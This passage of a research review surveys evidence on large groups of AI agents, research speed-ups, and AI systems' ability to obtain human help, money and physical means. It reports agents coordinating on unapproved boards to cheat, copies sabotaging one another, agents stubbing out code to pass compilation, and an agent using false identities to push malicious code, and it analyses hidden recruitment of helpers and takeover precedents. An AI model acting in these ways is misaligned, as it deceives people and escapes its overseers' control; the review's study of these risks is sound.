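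The records include about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was too much for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. They describe these agents as often unreliable, and warn that the summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents in the incident were. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, where it ran about 5% of the agents. Simpler facts, such as the number of messages, are more reliable than accounts of what particular agents intended.

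Nobody told the agents to form a group, but OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings. William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI thinks training models to work as subagents, which carry out tasks for a coordinating model, played an important part. This training may have made them defer to other agents' requests. OpenAI also says that its agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May. It erased one on 6 July, and two days later new agents built another.

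The training matters little to whether copies can organise, because a developer could train any capable model the same way. It matters more to whether copies would organise without it. Some evidence on this comes from another company's model. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across test runs through public code repositories.

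### Translating half a million lines of code

Bun is a widely used toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the programming language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Anthropic's Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral source.

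Sumner ran about 50 workflows, which are programs that hand out tasks to agents and collect the results. Up to 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw only the changed code, so that they would not simply accept the writer's reasoning.

The job was easy to divide because the old program consisted of 1,448 files that agents could translate one by one. Bun also had tests, with more than a million individual checks, that worked whatever language Bun was written in. An agent could therefore find out whether its translation behaved correctly without asking a person or another agent.

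The agents still interfered with each other's work. About two minutes after they began on the full set of files, some were discarding or hiding others' unfinished changes. Sumner banned the commands that did this and divided the agents among four copies of the project, because a separate copy for each agent would have filled the disk. The agents also shared one machine, and a single slow search could freeze its disk for minutes.

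Writing the code took less time than making it work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, but none of the code compiled, so the computer could not yet turn it into a working program. Sumner counted about 16,000 errors. The agents spent most of the remaining time making the pieces work together.

Sumner estimates that the same job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, or roughly 5,400 working hours. If 64 agents had run day and night for 11 days, they would have used almost 16,900 hours, about three times as many. On these rough figures, the project was fast because many agents worked around the clock, even though each achieved less per hour than an engineer would have. One agent working at the same pace would have needed nearly two years.

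Sumner chose the new language and decided to translate everything at once while changing as little as possible. Before the agents wrote any code, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He read the agents' output and changed their instructions when a fault recurred. For example, when he asked them to make the code compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders until he had reviewers reject such workarounds.

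The new version introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, that the reviewers and tests missed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Sumner also lists 128 older faults that the new version fixes. Anthropic used the new version in its own coding product, Claude Code, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence of it in the copy on his computer.

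### Building a compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an earlier project at Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler for the C language from scratch. A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of almost $20,000. Their compiler could build a working version of Linux, a very large operating system, for three types of processor.

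The group had no coordinator. An agent claimed a task by creating a text file with the task's name, and if two agents claimed the same one, the second had to choose another. This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could take a different failure.

Working in parallel stopped helping when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one enormous test. Every agent ran into the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that many programmers have developed over decades. He had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler handle the rest. If Linux then failed to run, the fault had to involve the files the agents' compiler had handled, and further trials could narrow it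 down. This let the agents look for different faults in different files at the same time.

Carlini had found a way to divide a job that could not be divided before, and this helped the project more than extra agents could have. He says he spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. According to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the finished code and concluded that AI is automating the writing of software, which makes design and long-term care more important.

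The agents' compiler relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on common PC processors, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all optimisations switched off. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed, which suggests that the model's own ability had become the limit.

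| Project | Agents | Who divided the work | How agents could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident | about 1,200 in total | the agents themselves | rarely possible |
| Bun port | up to 64 at once | Sumner, using workflows that Claude helped write | Bun's existing tests |
| C compiler | 16 | each agent chose its next task | tests that Carlini found or built |

The incident shows that a group of agents can divide up work without a person's help. The two software projects had a reliable way to check the work, which may be why they wasted less effort. A superhuman system might write better tests than Carlini did, but code is unusually cheap to test compared with running laboratory experiments.

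### The missing comparison

None of these three cases included a comparison with a single agent given the same job, computing budget and tools. There is still little doubt that using many agents saved time on the Bun port, since one copy could not have written and checked so much code in 11 days. The missing comparison matters more for the Hugging Face incident, where the claim is that the group could do things a single agent could not do at all.

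Anderson argues that sharing discoveries made the agents more capable and may have let them carry out an attack that would otherwise have failed. He also notes that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 1,200 were therefore a selected group, and other agents might have been less willing to join. The software projects are a selected sample too, because companies have more reason to publicise successes than failures.

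Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game playable on the web. With older models, the share of changes that reached the finished program fell steeply as the groups grew. Several newer models avoided this decline mostly by not editing each other's files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest model tested, both shared files and combined their work successfully. Making one agent the chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing controls and a pace that no human player could follow.

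Some of the trouble came from the agents' similarity. In one early trial, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of the project the same name. In another experiment, agents competing for time on a shared computer system sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. People competing for a shared resource also get in each other's way, but they are less likely to all choose the same bad tactic at once.

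Copies also fought when people gave them incompatible instructions. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another's work. Whether copies share the same aims, as Patel predicted, therefore depends on their instructions as well as the model. Models varied widely in their ability to make peace. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 trials, sometimes after one copy had locked the others out, while most trials with two older models ended by force or without a settlement.

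## How much of an AI's extra speed or numbers reaches the finished work

The agents that translated Bun wrote the new code in about two days, then spent most of the next nine days making it work. Faster thinking doesn't remove every such bottleneck, so a huge advantage in speed or numbers may lead to only slightly better results. But the advantage could also compound if AI systems speed up AI research.

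### Two limits on a speed-up

Suppose AI does a share *s* of a project *k* times faster than people did, and the rest takes as long as before. If the steps follow one another, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times faster. For example, if AI does 80% of a 100-day project 100 times faster, that part takes 0.8 days instead of 80, but the other 20 days remain. The project takes 20.8 days, which is about 4.8 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could make the project at most five times faster.

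Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Once AI is fast, giving it more of the work helps far more than making it faster. In the example, making the AI another ten times faster would raise the overall gain only from 4.8 to just under 5. Giving the original AI 90% of the work would raise it to 9.2.

Adding copies brings a different loss. One way to quantify this parallelisation penalty is to assume that output grows as the number of workers to the power λ. 1,000 copies would then do about 126 times as much work as one if λ is 0.7, and about 32 times as much if λ is 0.5. Both values of λ are illustrative rather than measured. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes a λ below 1 to parallel researchers duplicating each other's work, as many agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

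A single mind that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person avoids this second loss because it has no colleagues whose work it might duplicate, but it still faces the first, since a year-long drug trial takes a year however fast the doctor thinks. The table applies both formulas to a project in which only the thinking gets faster.

| Share of the work that is thinking | Gain from 1,000 copies (λ = 0.5) | Gain from one mind 1,000 times faster |
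|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.4 times | 5.0 times |
| 99% | 24 times | 91 times |
| 100% | 32 times | 1,000 times |

When a fifth of the work is something other than thinking, one fast AI is hardly better than many copies. The difference is large only for work that is almost all thinking, such as proving theorems.

### Whether thinking can replace computing power

Amdahl's law treats the slow part as fixed, but a better thinker may need less of it. AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. A better researcher might choose her experiments so well that she needs only a tenth as many. In that case, thinking and computing power are substitutes, meaning more of one can make up for less of the other. They are complements if more of one is little use without more of the other, as with cars and petrol.

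Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. In their standard formula, research output is (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where *K* is computing power, *L* is thinking, γ is the weight on computing power, and ρ is 1 − 1/σ. If the two have equal weight and thinking grows a hundredfold while computing power stays the same, output grows about thirtyfold when σ is 2, but less than twofold when σ is 0.5, the value that reproduces Amdahl's law.

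Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, which measures how easily computing power and staff substitute for each other, from the spending of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff pay in those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee, as would be expected if the two are good substitutes. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that a doubling of pay relative to the price of computing power goes with about six times as much computing power per employee.

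A second version of the calculation gave the opposite answer. It replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its leading models. Computing power became cheaper over the decade, but leading models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment at that size rose faster than pay. This version put σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

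The difference matters because, in Whitfill and Wu's model, better software alone can produce explosive progress if σ is above 1 and ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, explosive progress would require each discovery to make the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could set it off without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle which version is right. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct figures for the computing power that companies used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the companies used to train their main models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training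 runs, which would make the ratio nine to one instead of one to three. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that a ratio that changed over time could badly distort the second estimate.

The first estimate isn't secure either. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the dividing line.

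Whitfill and Wu also helped write the 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings "inconclusive". It suggests that AI companies give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does not answer the question, because its model covers only whether AI thinking can replace human thinking.

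A clever enough researcher might also avoid full-size experiments. If she could reliably predict the result of a large training run from one a thousandth of the size, she could test a thousand ideas with the compute of one full-size run. But small runs can be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others suggesting that better methods raised the efficiency of the initial stage of training by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. Some of the most valuable ideas may therefore look unimpressive until someone tries them at full size.

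### From written code to released software

Programming is the best place to measure how much of AI's speed reaches the finished work, because programmers' tools record each stage. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for others to check and add to the main program. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year, and he chose to measure productivity by counting pull requests.

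| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Pull requests per developer more than doubled, though not all of that was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, relative to other developers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Two other methods suggested average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They describe their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools.

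The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but its number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. If each reviewer had kept the same workload and people had still reviewed 89% of pull requests, the total could have grown only about 1.5 times. Instead, reviewers took on about twice as many each and approved more of them without comment, and the number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold on the study's figures.

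This did the company no obvious harm. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. But these measures can miss security holes, and code that works now may be hard to change later. The study shows that a company can get past a human bottleneck by relaxing its own rules, but not how much risk that adds.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in publicly available AI software from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. In a typical period, the rate was about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of AI use, though this gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight. For a group of contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell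 below 30%. People had reviewed only about half of that group's work even in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

Review is only one of the steps between writing code and releasing it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table gives its estimates of the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

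| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (sets of changes saved together) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers produced 17 times as much code but only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues conclude that human work at the later stages limits the gains, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. If the two had equal weight at a single stage and human effort stayed the same, that elasticity would mean that doubling AI's output raises the stage's output by 21%, and unlimited AI output raises it by 26%.

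The data may exaggerate the loss for two reasons. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, since an agent may use 100 lines where a person would use ten. A release also has no fixed size, so developers may be putting more into each one. But data on new applications show a similar pattern. The number of new applications has risen since mid-2025 in Apple's, Google's and Chrome's stores, with little change on a fourth site, SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. Either many of the extra applications weren't very good or users hadn't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

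### Research without a score to improve

AI agents do well at research tasks where a computer can score each attempt, such as making a small model train faster. They can try something, keep it if the score rises, and repeat. Much research has no such score, and researchers have to decide what would count as an answer.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how language models take on personas, the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper. It could spend $3,000 on its own thinking, with a separate budget for experiments, and could delegate tasks to other agents. The researchers who wrote the original papers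 then graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help. Most of the project members Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring one two out of six and the other one out of six. They found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify and said the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

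More time or money might not have helped. Both agents left more than half of their thinking budget unused, and one had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. They also had critics, including a separate agent that saw only the finished paper and judged it as a conference reviewer would. In fifteen rounds of review, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

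Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two of the project's leaders, Narayanan and Kapoor, had already argued that AI's effects will be gradual, though they published the reviews and one agent's full records so that others could judge. Repeating one task with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures, but newer models may do better. Running a million copies of the tested models might have produced a huge number of weak papers, and someone would have had to find any good ones among them.

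### What Anthropic reports about its own research

AI companies know most about how much AI speeds up AI research, but they also have an interest in what people believe about it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. This figure is self-reported and measures an early stage of the work. Little of the extra code in Demirer and colleagues' study became extra releases, so the figure is weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic calls its shortage of human reviewers a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

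In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This is another self-report, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

Amdahl's law shows how both findings could be true. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would be only 1.35 times faster. To double the pace, AI would have to remove half the time the work takes. This estimate is rough because 26% of the work may not take 26% of the time, and Claude also helps with work that people lead.

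In staff surveys, another kind of evidence, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider this estimate very likely too high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, also warns that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers. But METR thinks the risk report's argument could also underestimate the speedup, because AI could speed up research substantially before it can do all of it.

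### When faster research would sustain itself

Research compounds if each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. Suppose researchers double the efficiency of their training methods in 12 months, and each doubling makes further improvements arrive 2^*E* times as fast. If *E* is 1, every doubling takes 12 months, because each requires twice as much improvement as the last. If *E* is 0.5, the next two doublings take about 17 and 24 months. If *E* is 1.5, they take about 8.5 and 6 months, and the time keeps shrinking until something else limits progress.

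Cunningham and colleagues call the last case self-sustaining acceleration, which must happen without any increase in human labour or computing power. They measure how close AI research is to this point using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of training methods raises the score by about 4.5 points. For progress to accelerate by itself, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double the amount of research the company does, or increase it by about 15% for each point.

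The actual gain per point seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If Claude went from making no difference to making researchers four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. Doubling efficiency would then increase research about 1.5 times, which is not enough for self-sustaining acceleration. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

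These are averages, and recent points may be worth more than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and say their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They cite OpenAI's statement, also a company self-report, that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding assistance grew a hundredfold in six months. The increase suggests OpenAI finds the help increasingly valuable, but it doesn't measure what the help achieves. The estimate also assumes that research effort and training efficiency had grown at the same rate, about threefold a year, and some of the data behind that assumption are several years old.

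If acceleration starts, it could be brief. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one a hundred times more efficient but can't improve the other, the total cost falls by only about half. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so they expect a burst of progress in fields like programming and mathematics before a general one. A system could then become far better at improving its own code without becoming much better at medicine or politics.

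Companies can also use the money they earn from better models to buy more computing power, which removes one bottleneck in their research. Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback to be slower than the feedback through software. It also depends on customers, investors and chip makers, so an AI system would still need other people.

### Which bottlenecks people can remove

A company can quickly drop human review, but experiments take time partly for physical reasons that managers cannot change. To see how much this matters, suppose a 100-day project consists of 80 days of thinking, ten of human review and ten of experiments.

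| Change | Days the project takes | Times faster |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the thinking 100 times faster | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| The company also stops human review | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| AI also halves the number of experiments | 5.8 | 17 |

Skipping review would have made this project only about 11% faster before AI, but it makes the project almost twice as fast once AI cuts the thinking to less than a day. The faster AI becomes, the more a company gains by removing the people who check the AI's work. The company can also have AI do the reviewing, as the one He and colleagues studied did.

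The poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found is a weakness in current models, not a human habit or a physical limit. A superhuman system would by definition not have this weakness in the work at which it was superhuman. Much of the human work that slows down software releases also reflects the limits of current models. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 describes how programmers used the tools available between 2022 and 2026, and it could rise if AI also took over testing and release.

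Money can ease some physical bottlenecks but not others. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, and the world's stock of AI computing power grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But experiments often depend on the results of earlier ones. If five training runs take two months each and have to be done in sequence, they take ten months regardless of how many agents are available. More chips might shorten each run, and a better researcher might need three runs instead of five.

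Other experiments, like Kelly's with growing cells, can't go faster no matter how much money is spent. A superhuman system might find an early sign in patients' blood that predicts a treatment's long-term effect, but somebody would first have to confirm that the sign is reliable, which could take years. Such delays affect only projects that need this kind of evidence. A system could get faster results by working on software, where many tests take minutes.

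## Whether AI systems can obtain human help, money and physical means

An AI system that writes software faster than people can review it can't carry a replacement chip into a data centre. Until robots can do such physical work, the system depends on people for it. It might persuade them, pay them or act through somebody who can give them orders.

### Persuading strangers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. In most of the conversations, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine.

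The human experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a non-political conversation.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
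|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the improvement was too small to be statistically clear.

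The AI's lead seems to come from writing more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A group of people, such as five debaters researching and writing at the same time, might be able to copy this advantage, but the study didn't test teams.

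In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. If the AI's effect shrank by the same proportion each month, it halved in under four months. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

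Giving away 21 pence of a bonus is a much smaller commitment than running a warehouse for a stranger for a year. Someone who helps for a year has time to reconsider, ask a friend's opinion or demand more money. An AI system could keep talking to that person, which might sustain its influence, but the study didn't test repeated persuasion. It also didn't compare the AI with people the participants already knew and trusted.

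However, an AI system might not need to persuade the average person. If it needs only one helper, it succeeds as long as anyone it approaches agrees. If one person in 10,000 would agree to a strange request, a system that approached 50,000 people independently would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one helper. But if one person in 1,000 reported the request, the system would also be reported about 50 times. Mass persuasion therefore works much better for a system that doesn't need to stay hidden.

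### A maintainer who refused

In a real case from July 2026, a person refused an AI agent's request. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

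Persuasion is less effective when people can check a request before agreeing to it. The maintainer could inspect the code, so this was a harder test for the AI than Hackenburg and colleagues' chats. Participants in those chats had little sense of which claims were false, and inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones.

One refusal is weak evidence of how often other people would refuse. AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance kept the agent from succeeding. It also can't say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Mistakes in the set-up made some runs harder than intended.

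### Running a business

Several agents have tried to earn money by running small businesses. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. Anthropic reported that the agent lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. For a second phase, Anthropic used a newer model and added an AI "chief executive" to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts then fell by about 80%, though The Decoder calls the new hierarchy's results mixed. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but that the agent remained naive about contracts and impostors.

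Andon Labs later opened a real shop. In April 2026 it gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and a payment card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire. After five months the shop had taken in about $20,000, and just over $60,000 of the original money was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

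The true loss is probably larger than those figures suggest. If the shop's takings went into the same account, about $60,000 had left it. The AI cost about $20,000 over the period. Rent is $7,500 a month, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, or $37,500 for five months. Together these come to about $57,500, which would leave almost nothing for stock and the wages of three employees, so Andon Labs must be covering some of the costs.

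Luna priced a $25 book at $48. It approved every request for time off, even when the shop had to close for lack of staff. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended firing the worker only after Andon Labs told it to look up its rules. Some of the losses may come from leniency rather than inability, since Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson points to tests in which more ruthless models made more money.

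A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm did no better at first. Its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and repeatedly forgot what it had already bought. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* reports that the café spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000 before Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5, which ordered less.

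A superhuman shopkeeper would by definition not forget its own rules or order gloves for a café that already had thousands, but other obstacles would remain. Andon Labs signed the San Francisco lease and helped with permits, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Andon Labs is also the legal employer of the staff, who do the physical work (Fortune, 2026). In Sweden, most business dealings require BankID, an electronic identity that belongs to a person. Mona could not get one and had to find ways around the requirement.

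An AI system could ask a person to hold a lease, a bank account or an identity on its behalf. But the law would probably treat the money in the account as that person's, so she could keep it and the system could not sue her. People who do business through a nominee also risk losing their money this way, and they usually rely on a contract, a family tie or a threat to prevent it. A system without legal rights would have to make continued cooperation worth more to her than the money.

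### Hands-on skill

Some of the people an AI system needed would have to have manual skills. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether advice from AI models can make up for a lack of laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five laboratory tasks, without human guidance. Three of the tasks formed the core of a procedure for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

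Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI may have helped people grow cells, since 69% succeeded with it and 55% without it. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62.

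The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the low rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

One problem was that the models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Video may convey tacit knowledge, such as sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells by eye, better than text. People who used the AI more were not clearly more successful.

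However, more than half of the novices managed to grow cells without AI or a teacher, far more than the researchers expected, even though this also relies on tacit knowledge. Of the participants with AI, 40% never showed it a picture. A superhuman adviser watching through a camera might teach better than the mid-2025 models did, but participants would still have to do the practising themselves.

A system with money could avoid the problem by hiring people who already have the skill, but experienced technicians are better able than novices to recognise a suspicious order.

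### Small forces with local allies

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that a small force can take over a large society if it finds allies inside it. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Both had better weapons than their opponents, and both exploited local conflicts. Kokotajlo concluded that an AI system might take over without being stronger than the rest of the world combined.

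Disease is an obvious alternative explanation, since smallpox reached the Aztec capital during the war. Kokotajlo's third example, in which the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean, is less open to this objection because epidemics gave the invaders no comparable advantage there. But controlling ports is a much smaller achievement than ruling an empire.

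Historians give the allies more of the credit. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), argues that the conquerors' own accounts exaggerated what a few Spaniards did. Most of the soldiers who besieged the Aztec capital were indigenous. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state that had long been at war with the Aztecs and for which the Spaniards were useful allies. When the Aztecs drove Cortés out of the city in 1520, his surviving men recovered in Tlaxcala. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war, and an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

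Famous conquests are also a selected sample, and the odds for a small force would look much worse if failures were counted. For example, Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico.

Even with these cautions, the precedent is evidence that a system need not outmatch everyone at once. It would need a group that expected to gain from helping it, such as the weaker side in a war. The Spaniards also received more ships, men and horses from their own society. A system that had escaped from its developer would have no such support, though one that a government put in charge of its army would have it from the start.

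### When rulers need fewer people

Every ruler has depended on soldiers, officials and engineers who could refuse orders. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI workers could remove this check by replacing these people, which would let a leader seize power alone or with a very small group.

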